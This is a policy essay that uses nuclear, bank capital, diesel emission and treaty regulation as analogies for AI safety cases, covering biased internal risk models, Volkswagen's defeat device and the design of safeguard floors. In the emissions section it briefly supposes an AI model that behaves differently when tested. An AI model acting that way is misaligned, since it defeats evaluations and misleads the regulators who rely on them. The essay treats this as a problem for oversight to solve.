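The November rule reduces independent review by limiting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, mainly to new designs and significant safety questions. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, counted 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. Comments close on 17 December, so the NRC could still withdraw the rule.

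For about 50 years, US nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation exposure below fixed dose limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing the ALARA requirement and leaving the limits unchanged. Facilities would instead have to take specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

The NRC objects that ALARA does not specify when radiation exposure has been reduced enough. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), Nieh said that designers of new reactors were "trying to hit a moving target" when deciding how much shielding to install. The agency also concluded that keeping ALARA as a separate duty can add cost without a measurable safety benefit. Executive Order 14300 went further and called both ALARA and the model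 behind it "flawed". That model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold.

Critics have warned against loosening these protections, partly because they worry that doses will gradually rise towards the limits. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, the NRC replies that the limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects, and that it expects remaining standards and industry practice to prevent such a rise. This is plausible for existing plants, which have had ALARA programmes for decades, but less reassuring for new ones.

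ALARA was also useful because its standard could change. When better shielding gets cheaper, a lower dose becomes reasonably achievable, so the duty gets stricter without anyone rewriting it. The fixed limits have not tightened in the same way. The US limit for workers is 5 rem a year, while since 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection has recommended an average of no more than 2 rem a year over five years. Removing ALARA would leave new plants with the fixed limits, which have been harder to tighten.

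The NRC's other July proposal would let renewed licences run for up to 40 years, which could eventually allow a reactor to operate for 100. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports the NRC's reasons: Congress chose the original 40-year licence on antitrust and financial grounds, not for safety, and the NRC says operators are finding and fixing ageing problems in time. The same proposal would make it harder for the NRC to demand changes to certified designs, since increased standardisation would no longer be a valid reason. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the whole package would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

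McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, told the NRC that guardrails must remain to ensure adequate protection. Longer renewals would also mean fewer scheduled reviews of an old plant as a whole. Renewal reviews are already narrower than European reviews because they deal mainly with ageing and do not assess how far the plant falls short of current standards.

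*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing facilities. The NRC expects to issue the final rule in March 2027. The current backfit rule generally does not apply when the NRC relaxes a requirement, as Allison and colleagues explain, so the NRC could drop ALARA without a backfit analysis. If a later commission wanted thicker shielding in reactors licensed in the meantime, it would have to show that the benefit was substantial and worth the cost of refitting, or that the public did not have adequate protection without it.

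## Bank capital rules that relied on banks' own risk models

The American backfit rule usually requires the nuclear regulator to work out what a new safeguard is worth. From 2007, bank supervisors in many countries instead let large banks estimate the riskiness of their own loans, and those estimates determined how much capital the banks needed. This arrangement is closer to a frontier AI safety case than the rules for chemicals, devices or reactors, because the firm argues that its risk is below a stated level, an outsider reviews the evidence, and the firm saves money if the evidence looks good.

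### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is roughly the money that its shareholders have put into it or left in it. A bank that has funded $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors lose anything. The bank lends out its capital along with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Banks usually want to hold less capital than their regulators want them to, since it is a relatively expensive source of funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains.

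The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, issued the first international capital requirement, Basel I, in 1988. The committee's standards have no legal force until countries adopt them. Basel I gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its "risk-weighted assets", and needed capital of at least 8 percent of that total. A $100 company loan, weighted at 100 percent, required $8 of capital, while a $100 mortgage, weighted at 50 percent, required $4.

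Under these weights, a loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, which gave banks a reason to choose the riskier borrower and collect the higher interest. In 2004 the Committee published Basel II, which let banks choose between a standard approach, with mostly fixed weights for company loans, and internal models, which used the banks' own statistical estimates of risk.

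*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) describes how German supervisors checked banks' risk models. A bank had to show that it had used a model for its own lending decisions for at least three years, and that the model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. Supervisors audited banks on site, and banks had to compare their estimates with actual defaults every year.

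But the Basel Committee also set the formula so that banks with approved models would need less capital than under the standard approach, because the models were expensive to build and it wanted to give banks a reason to build them. Basel II therefore demanded much more evidence than Basel I but required less capital from the banks that supplied it.

### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

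Basel II was meant to make a bank hold enough capital for a year so bad that it should happen only once in a thousand years. For a loan to a company, the formula was:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

- K is the capital required, as a share of the loan.
- PD is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- LGD is the loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank loses if that happens.
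- R measures how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble together. The regulator fixes it at very nearly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD).
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.999), about 3.09, stands for the one-in-a-thousand year.
- M is an adjustment for maturity, which equals 1 for a one-year loan.

The expression that begins with Φ gives the share of similar borrowers who would default in the terrible year. The formula subtracts PD because a bank should cover its ordinary losses out of income.

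Suppose a bank makes one-year loans with a loss given default of 45 percent and reports a default probability of 1 percent. R is then about 0.193, and about 14.0 percent of the borrowers would default in the terrible year. Subtracting the ordinary 1 percent leaves 13.0 percent, and 45 percent of that is 5.9 percent, so the bank needs $5.90 of capital for every $100 it lends. If it reports a default probability of 0.5 percent instead, it needs only $4.20.

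| Reported default probability | Defaults in the terrible year | Capital required | Equivalent risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 52% |
| 1.0% | 14.0% | 5.9% | 73% |
| 2.5% | 20.9% | 8.3% | 103% |
| 3.0% | 22.5% | 8.8% | 110% |

On $10 billion of these loans, the lower estimate reduces required capital by about $170 million. A supervisor would find it hard to prove the estimate wrong, because with 200 borrowers, a default rate of 0.5 percent means one expected default a year and a rate of 1 percent means two.

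Lowering a borrower's estimated probability of default from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces required capital by more than three times as much as lowering it from 3 percent to 2.5 percent. A bank that wants to understate risk therefore gains most by doing so for borrowers who already look safe.

### What German banks reported

A study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, first circulated in 2014, covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied to use internal models, but they made about half of the loans. Each of these banks moved whole portfolios to the models in stages, in an order agreed with its supervisor, and could not move them back.

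For several years, the same banks estimated default probabilities for loans in both approved portfolios and portfolios still waiting for approval. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed only in the approved portfolios. Behn and colleagues compared the two sets of loans using 2008 to 2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

| | Portfolios awaiting approval | Approved portfolios |
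|---|---|---|
| Average reported default probability | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.7% | 8.9% |

Banks reported that the approved portfolios were safer, but borrowers in them defaulted more often in every year of the study. The working papers conclude that the approved models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error given an average prediction of 1.8 percent. Banks lost about as much or slightly more per euro lent in the approved portfolios as in the others, but held less capital against them.

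The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

### Strategy or honest error

The recession can't explain the gap, because the same banks' other estimates were about right on average in the same years. The gap also lasted through the recovery.

The borrowers in the two groups could have been different, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year. Collateral affects how much a bank loses after a default, but it should hardly affect that chance. Across the tests, including those that compared the same firm in the same year, estimates in approved portfolios were 22 to 45 percent lower.

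Under the capital formula, a small cut in a firm's estimated default probability reduces required capital most when the firm looks safe. If banks were lowering their estimates to reduce required capital, the gap should be largest for those firms. For firms with below-median default probabilities, the models in approved portfolios underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more than the others did. For riskier firms, the difference was not statistically significant. Unintentional errors might also be larger for safe firms, because they default so rarely that there is little data, but that problem should have affected the unapproved models too.

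Interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. They charged more for loans in portfolios approved for their own risk models, which they reported as safer, than for other loans, even to the same firm in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank can also charge more because the borrower cannot get a loan elsewhere.

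They consider several other explanations:

- Banks moved the portfolios with the best data first. This should have made the approved estimates more accurate, so it makes the result more surprising.
- Banks may have been overcautious about the unapproved portfolios to please the supervisor. Those estimates were slightly too high in four of the five years, so there may be something in this. But a model that overpredicted defaults was not supposed to get approval either, and caution doesn't explain why the gap was concentrated among safe-looking firms.
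- Supervisors may have made the models worse by stopping banks from adjusting them. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. Under the "advanced" version of the rules, banks also estimated their own loss given default. They had lower risk weights than banks under the simpler version in four of the five years, and higher losses in all five.

This is strong evidence that the capital savings biased the estimates, but much weaker evidence that anyone lied, because a modeller who always chose the defensible data set with fewer defaults would produce the same pattern. The published version, *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), adds that underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. It still covers only one country and does not assess whether internal models did more harm than good overall.

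The result is bad news for safety cases, because bank supervisors had much better evidence than AI regulators are likely to have. Supervisors could check each model against thousands of loans and a new set of defaults every year, but nobody can check a claimed one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe this way. An AI regulator could still do something similar to the interest-rate comparison by comparing a safety case with estimates the developer made for other purposes. If a company calls a model harmless in its safety case but has bought expensive insurance against its misuse or forbidden most of its staff to use it, reviewers should ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

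### More capital, and a check that ignores the models

In June 2007 the British regulator approved the internal models of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank. In July the bank announced that it would need less capital and raised its interim dividend by about 30 percent. In September depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their money. The run happened because Northern Rock ran out of short-term funding, not because of the approval, but the bank had been about to pay out some of the capital it would soon need.

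In response to the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee published Basel III in 2010. Before the crisis, banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, but only 2 percent had to be common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits). The rest could include long-term debt and similar instruments, which in practice often absorbed no losses until the bank had failed. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity to 4.5 percent and added a 2.5 percent buffer, which a bank can use only if it limits dividends and bonuses. The Committee later added a surcharge for the largest banks.

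These percentages still applied to risk-weighted assets, which the banks' own models helped determine. If a bank's models halve its risk-weighted assets, doubling the percentage only returns its required capital to the original level.

Basel III dealt with this partly through a leverage ratio, which compares capital with a bank's total exposures and uses no risk weights. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 20 percent, so its risk-weighted assets are $200 billion. The risk-based minimum for "Tier 1" capital, mostly common equity, is 8.5 percent with the buffer, or $17 billion. A leverage ratio of 3 percent requires $30 billion, and the bank can't reduce that by changing its models. The drawback, as under Basel I, is that a bank constrained by the leverage ratio needs as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one.

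The Committee raised the amount of capital banks had to hold within about two years of the crisis, but it did not restrict the models themselves until 2017. Behn and colleagues report that a 2013 Committee study showed banks' risk estimates varied widely even for identical exposures. The 2017 standard stopped banks from using internal models for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failures. It also stopped them from estimating what share of a loan they would lose if a large company defaulted, and it set minimum values for many of the estimates they could still make.

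### The output floor

The 2017 standard also limited how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion, so its minimum capital, at 8 percent, rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. If the models give $80 billion, the floor has no effect.

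In the earlier lending example, the standard approach requires 8 percent, so the floor, at 72.5 percent of that, is 5.8 percent. A bank that reports a default probability of 1 percent needs 5.9 percent, just above the floor. If it reports 0.5 percent, its models give 4.2 percent, but a bank with only such loans would still have to hold 5.8 percent. The floor removes nearly all the benefit of the lower estimate, even for an honest bank whose borrowers really do have a 0.5 percent chance of default. Because the floor applies to a bank's total, a bank with plenty of other assets above the floor can still gain from underreporting default risk on some of its loans.

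The European Union has weakened the floor for this type of loan. Until the end of 2032, banks there can apply a standard weight of 65 percent instead of 100 to a company without a credit rating if they estimate the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5 percent. For a bank that reports 0.5 percent, the standard requirement drops to 5.2 percent and the floor to 3.8 percent. The requirement from the bank's models is 4.2 percent, which is above the floor, so the bank keeps the whole saving. A bank can therefore use its own estimate to lower a floor that was supposed to protect against unreliable estimates.

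A similar floor could work for AI. A regulator could set default safeguards for every powerful model, such as a required level of security and monitoring, and let a developer drop some of them if its safety case shows they are unnecessary. But no safety case could reduce the safeguards below a fixed minimum. This would limit the damage from a biased safety case, though developers whose models really are harmless would have to do some pointless work. As the European exception shows, the minimum should not depend on the developer's own claims about the model.

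### Delays in Europe and Britain

The Basel Committee wanted countries to start applying the 2017 standard in 2022 and reach the full output floor in 2027. It delayed both dates by a year during the Covid pandemic. The EU started in January 2025 with a floor of 50 percent, which is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. It has postponed the new rules for banks' trading activities twice, to January 2027.

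Britain moved its start date for the Basel 3.1 rules from 2025 to 2026 and then to January 2027. When the Bank of England announced the delay to 2027, in January 2025, it said it wanted to see what the United States would do. A country that raises capital requirements on its own puts its banks at a disadvantage, so each has a reason to wait for the others. AI regulators would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse because most leading developers are in two countries.

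### American rules: fewer models and less capital

US regulators had relied less on internal models from the start. After the crisis, Congress made the standard approach a minimum for every bank, so the largest banks had to calculate their capital using both that approach and their own models, and meet the stricter result. In July 2023 the three federal banking agencies, including the Federal Reserve, proposed implementing the 2017 standard and dropping internal models for credit risk. They estimated that this would raise capital requirements for the affected bank groups by 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts the increase from the 2023 proposal at 9 percent, the same figure EconoTimes reports for the largest banks under a softer 2024 plan.

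Neither plan took effect. The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes "significant backlash" to the 2023 version. The bargaining model described earlier would predict difficulty in changing the rules, because the post-crisis requirements were already quite strict and those who could block a change had little reason to fear keeping the existing requirements.

In March 2026, the agencies, led by President Trump's appointees, made what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a "second full attempt" at the 2017 standard. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the new proposal would also remove internal models for credit and operational risk. The largest banks would use one set of calculations instead of two.

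The overall amount of capital would fall, but not because of the removal of the models. The Congressional Research Service added up the agencies' estimates for this proposal and several other recent changes:

| Banks | Change that raises required capital | Net effect of all the changes |
|---|---|---|
| The largest and most international | New calculation without internal models: +1.6% | −6% |
| Other banks with more than $100 billion in assets | Counting most unrealised gains and losses on securities: +2.6% | −5.6% |

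For the largest banks, three other changes more than cancel out the 1.6 percent increase: easier stress tests, a smaller surcharge for systemically important banks (2.3 percent on average instead of 2.7), and a weaker leverage ratio. By banning banks' own models, the proposal would take away the discretion that German banks used so profitably, but the package as a whole would lower the amount of capital the largest US banks must hold. They would therefore have a thinner cushion if the fixed weights turn out to be wrong.

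The weaker leverage ratio is already in force. For the parent companies of the eight largest US banks, the requirement was 5 percent. It is now 3 percent plus half of a surcharge that depends on the bank's importance to the financial system. With a surcharge of 2 percent, the requirement is 4 percent, so a company with exposures of $1 trillion needs $40 billion of capital instead of $50 billion. The Federal Reserve (2025) expected the change to reduce the parent companies' overall capital requirements by less than 2 percent, because they also have to meet other requirements. But the change weakens the only requirement that does not depend on an estimate of risk by banks or regulators.

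There is a reasonable case for some loosening. In the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), the opening speaker says the post-crisis rules made banks substantially more resilient, but that almost two decades of experience have shown that parts of them may need recalibration. The OCC (2026), another of the three agencies, expects capital to stay substantially higher than before the crisis. If so, much of the tightening has lasted, even though regulators are now reversing part of it. Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) reported in June that the large banks wanted to go further and had asked for more changes to a proposal that was already meant to reduce their capital.

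Some of the other changes deal with drift towards strictness. Many bank rules apply above a fixed dollar amount, and some of those amounts have not changed in four decades, so inflation has brought smaller and smaller banks under rules written for bigger ones. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was working on a proposal to update its own thresholds every five years. The March package would raise the threshold for special rules on trading risk from $1 billion to $5 billion in one step, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

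Bowman also said she expected the capital rules to be final shortly. Gayed reports that the Federal Reserve's board will vote on them on 10 December 2026. Until the agencies adopt them, the largest US banks have to calculate their capital both ways.

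## European car emission limits raised in successive steps

Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut the limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars by 84 percent, in three steps and with years of notice to carmakers. The limits tightened as supporters of weak first safety cases hope, but emissions on the road fell much less. Carmakers lowered their measured emissions by designing cars for the official test, much as German banks had lowered their reported risk by making favourable estimates.

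### How the limits fell

Engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx) when they burn fuel in air. One of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, harms health and makes up a much larger share of the NOx from diesel engines than from petrol engines. The EU first regulated vehicle emissions in 1970 and introduced its numbered Euro standards in the early 1990s, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Euro 1 and Euro 2 set a combined limit for NOx and unburnt fuel, and NOx has had its own limit since Euro 3.

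| Standard | New models from | All new cars from | Diesel NOx limit (g/km) | Petrol NOx limit (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | January 2000 | January 2001 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Euro 4 | January 2005 | January 2006 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Euro 5 | September 2009 | January 2011 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Euro 6 | September 2014 | September 2015 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The limits were easier to tighten because they were set in grams per kilometre, so legislators could change the number without redesigning the rest of the law. They also agreed on two steps at a time. *Emission limit values for different vehicle types in Europe*, a table from Defra, the British environment ministry, lists the same 1998 directive for Euro 3 and Euro 4. One regulation later set both Euro 5 and Euro 6. AirClim's *Legislation on vehicles and fuels* dates its adoption to December 2006, nearly eight years before Euro 6 applied to any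 car. The second step of each pair needed no new political agreement, and carmakers could plan their next engines around it.

The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that the equipment available when legislators adopted Euro 5 and Euro 6 could already meet their NOx limits, on the road as well as in the laboratory. Some diesel cars reduce NOx by feeding part of the exhaust back into the engine, and others use urea to break it down in the exhaust or catch it in a trap.

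Finally, the limits applied only to new cars, starting with new models, so nobody had to refit a car they already owned. The same exemption kept old American coal plants running. It does less damage with cars because they wear out sooner, but the Court of Auditors still expected city air to take many years to improve.

### Twenty minutes on rollers

Before selling a new model in the EU, a manufacturer needs a "type-approval" from a national authority, which is valid in every member state. For NOx, approval used to depend on a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Some manufacturers adjusted the brakes, chose favourable tyre pressures or disconnected the alternator for the test.

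Regulators had good reason to use an artificial test, because they need to compare cars fairly and traffic, hills and weather make every real journey different. But the EU kept the same test cycle from 1990 until 2017 while it lowered the limits, and each cut gave carmakers more reason to concentrate on emissions during the 20-minute test.

### What cars emitted on the road

In 2014 researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, gathered on-road measurements from 15 recent diesel cars, taken with portable gas analysers connected to the exhaust pipes. *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) reports that the cars emitted an average of 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit for NOx over 97 trips.

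The average car in the study emitted 7.1 × 0.08 = 0.57 grams per kilometre, more than the 0.50 that Euro 3 had allowed in 2000. It would have failed that 14-year-old limit if the limit had applied on the road.

Fifteen cars is a small sample, and it mixed European models with American ones that had to meet a different standard. The two worst cars, at about 24 and 25 times the Euro 6 limit, raised the average, but the median car still emitted about six times the limit. NOx also stayed high when Franco and colleagues excluded steep hills, hard acceleration and cold weather, so harsh driving conditions were not to blame. One of the two worst cars had done well on both the American and the European laboratory tests.

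On the same trips, the cars' average emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel stayed well below the limits. The laboratory test therefore had some value, but it failed for the pollutant that was hardest to control in diesel cars.

ICCT (2014) also compared the limits with estimated on-road emissions for each standard. For Euro 5, for example, the on-road estimate was 4.4 times the limit (0.8 versus 0.18).

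| Standard | Limit (g/km) | On-road estimate (g/km) | Ratio | Excess (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Euro 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.55 |
| Euro 5 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.62 |
| Euro 6 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 0.52 |

The limit fell by 84 percent but on-road emissions fell by only 40 percent, so the ratio of on-road emissions to the limit rose. That rise is a little misleading, because cars were not getting dirtier. On-road emissions fell by about as many grams as the limit did, so the excess over the limit stayed at roughly half a gram.

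Other measurements suggest that the early steps achieved less. Transport & Environment (2018), a campaign group, used more than 700,000 roadside readings and found almost no reduction in NOx from diesel cars built between 1996 and 2015. The OECD reports that real-world NOx emissions stayed roughly constant from Euro 1 to Euro 5, while the limit fell by a factor of five.

Euro 6 seems to have reduced emissions, even with the old test. In a larger set of tests, ICCT found that Euro 5 diesels emitted an average of 0.74 grams per kilometre, or 4.1 times their limit, and Euro 6 diesels emitted 0.36 grams, or 4.5 times theirs. Emissions fell by about half, while the limit fell by 56 percent. But only 10 percent of the Euro 6 cars would have met their limit on the road.

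### The Volkswagen case

Some of the gap was due to fraud. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American emission rules, and the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device" in 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide. The device was software that switched the emission controls on when it recognised a laboratory test and off in ordinary driving. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit (Chu, 2018, *Emissions from most diesel cars in Europe greatly exceed laboratory testing levels*).

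However, the gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe would have been large even if Volkswagen had been honest. When authorities in eight countries retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all Euro 5 and Euro 6 models emitted far more on the road than the limits allowed. Parliament's inquiry concluded that a majority of diesel vehicles seemed to use some kind of defeat strategy. It also found that some manufacturers, to save money, had chosen equipment that met the limits only in the laboratory. The best car in the 2014 study averaged almost exactly the Euro 6 limit on the road, so the limit was achievable.

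The EU regulation that set Euro 5 and Euro 6 also banned defeat devices. But the inquiry found that member states had not enforced the ban, and that most had not run extra tests to find out why road and laboratory results differed so much. Carmakers, unlike truck makers, did not have to tell regulators how their emission controls worked.

In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty, among other payments. By early 2019 no EU member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules, although several had used consumer or commercial law.

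### Testing cars on the road

The European Commission had known about the gap since at least 2011, when its own research centre reported a significant discrepancy and the Commission set up a working group. The regulation behind Euro 5 and Euro 6 already required the Commission to keep the test under review and adapt it if it stopped reflecting real driving, but set no deadline. The working group chose on-road testing with portable equipment in October 2012. A committee of member states approved the test in October 2015, the month after the Volkswagen case broke, and all new cars have had to pass it since September 2019.

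The emissions test became entrenched in these years, although the limit did not. Parliament's inquiry blamed the Commission for not pushing the working group harder, and member states for not taking an active part in it. The exposure of Volkswagen's cheating seems to have sped up a reform already under way.

In the new test, a car drives on public roads through urban, rural and motorway sections. Its NOx emissions, both for the whole trip and for the urban part, must stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". The Commission first proposed a factor of 1.6 for diesels, or 0.128 grams per kilometre. The final rules set the factor at 2.1 (0.168 grams) until the end of 2020 and 1.43 (0.114 grams) after that. The margin that remained after 2020 was meant to cover the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

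Even the looser maximum made a large difference. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had met its limit of 0.168 grams, which is 63 percent below the roughly 0.45 grams that earlier Euro 6 diesels had averaged on the road. The Court of Auditors attributes the improvement mainly to better exhaust treatment, and thinks emissions would have fallen further under the maximum the Commission first proposed.

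These results come from the approval test, so they don't show what the cars emit in every kind of driving. The test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and carmakers could design for the new conditions as they did for the old ones. The reform also did little about older cars. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million, but the limited data suggest the recalls had only a small effect on NOx.

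The EU also introduced market surveillance to catch cars that pass the test and then pollute. Member states must now check vehicles already in use, and independent groups may run their own checks. The Commission can test cars, withdraw approvals and penalise manufacturers. Since May 2016 carmakers have also had to declare their emission-control strategies when they apply for approval. The Court of Auditors warned that the effectiveness of the checks would depend on how member states ran them, and that high costs might limit independent testing.

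### Raising the limit and improving the test

Suppose a diesel car emits 0.07 grams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory and 0.45 on the road. If the EU halves the laboratory limit from 0.08 to 0.04, the carmaker can retune the car for the 20-minute test cycle and leave its road emissions unchanged. A road test with a limit of 0.168 would force the carmaker to cut road emissions by more than 60%, even though the limit looks weaker because it is about twice the old laboratory one.

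A safety case that relies on evaluations can fail in the same way, because a stricter pass mark adds little safety if a model behaves differently when tested. Reviewers would also need evidence from ordinary use and to keep checking after release.

The EU lowered the emission limit three times before it replaced the laboratory test. Work on a better test began in 2007 and took ten years. This fits the earlier prediction that the kind of evidence a regulator asks for is harder to change than the amount.

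The new cycle soon led to another distortion, in carbon dioxide figures. The Commission wanted to set future targets as percentage cuts from carmakers' 2021 figures, so a carmaker with high figures in 2021 would have an easier target later. In 2018 the Commission found that, for 114 newly approved vehicles, manufacturers had declared CO₂ emissions averaging about 4.5 percent above the measured values. Under a 30 percent cut, a fleet measured at 100 grams per kilometre would have to reach 70, but only about 73 if the carmaker declared 104.5. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

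### Euro 7

The Commission proposed Euro 7 in November 2022, with a NOx limit of 0.06 grams per kilometre for diesel cars, the same as for petrol. Disputes over how strict to make the rules delayed the start from mid-2025 to November 2026, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*. These disputes also led to the lower diesel limit being dropped. Auto.it's *Euro 7, cinque giorni al via* (2026) reports that the NOx limits are unchanged, so the diesel limit is still the 0.08 grams that took effect in 2014.

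Most of the conditions that had made the earlier cuts easy remained, since legislators could still measure NOx, give carmakers notice and exempt existing cars. IPA, a trade body for the platinum metals industry, says technology for further reductions exists but carmakers will have no incentive to use it. Its members supply metals for catalytic converters, so it has an interest in stricter limits, but Parliament's inquiry had also considered a lower diesel limit justified.

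These conditions evidently make tightening easier but don't cause it. One difference is that Euro 6 was the last step in the old regulation, so the next cut needed a new political agreement. The bargaining model described earlier also fits, because opponents of a stricter limit could hold out for Euro 6, which they already met.

Euro 7 did tighten other requirements. Energynomics reports stricter particle requirements for cars and vans, and stricter limits on several pollutants from buses and heavy trucks. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) explains that the rules also cover brakes, tyres and batteries. On-board monitors will give drivers information on pollutant emissions, according to a European Parliament summary. Euro 7 has applied to new models of cars and vans since 29 November 2026, and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later.

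## Reviews fixed in advance in environmental treaties

The diesel limit had no further scheduled cuts after Euro 6, but two environmental treaties planned later revisions from the start. Within three years of signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, governments had replaced a planned 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments make new climate pledges every five years, but the latest round hardly changed the warming that scientists expect.

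### What happens if nobody acts

The term "review clause" tends to cover any provision for later revision, and these provisions differ a lot in what happens when the parties do nothing.

| Provision | What it demands | If the parties do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | Reconsider the rule at a set time | The old rule continues |
| Duty to revise | Adopt a new rule by a set date | They are in breach, but the old rule usually continues |
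| Presumption of progress | Make each new commitment stricter than the last | The last commitment continues until its end date |
| Sunset clause | Renew the rule | The rule lapses |
| Scheduled step | Nothing further | The rule gets stricter |

A duty to review is the easiest to satisfy, because the parties can study a rule and then leave it unchanged. A duty to revise is stronger if somebody can enforce it, as when a court orders an agency to issue an overdue rule. No court can make nearly 200 governments agree on a treaty. A presumption that requirements will get stronger over time discourages the parties from weakening them, but doesn't specify how much they must tighten each time.

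A sunset clause is a gamble because it can strengthen or weaken a rule, depending on who can block the renewal. In the earlier bargaining example, the existing rule is at 4, the reformer wants 8, and the veto player wants 5, so the reformer gets only 6. If the rule is about to lapse, the alternative to a deal is 0, so the veto player will accept anything up to 10 and the reformer gets 8. But if the veto player wants only 1, she will refuse anything above 2. The rule then gets weaker, whereas the reformer could have kept it at 4 if it had no sunset clause.

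### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The parties can tighten the limit on a chemical through a procedure called an adjustment. Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), it works like this:

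1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they have exhausted all efforts, they can vote, and the adjustment passes with a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.
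4. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice, and binds every party.

The voting rule was slightly different in 1987, when the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. This gave large users more weight.

A majority vote can allow a limit to tighten when consensus would not. Suppose nine countries each want a different strictness level, from 1 to 9, and the existing limit is 3. Under consensus, the countries that want 1, 2 and 3 will block any increase. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs six votes, so it has to satisfy the country that wants 4. That country will accept anything up to 5, which is as close to its preferred level as the existing limit is, so the limit can rise to 5.

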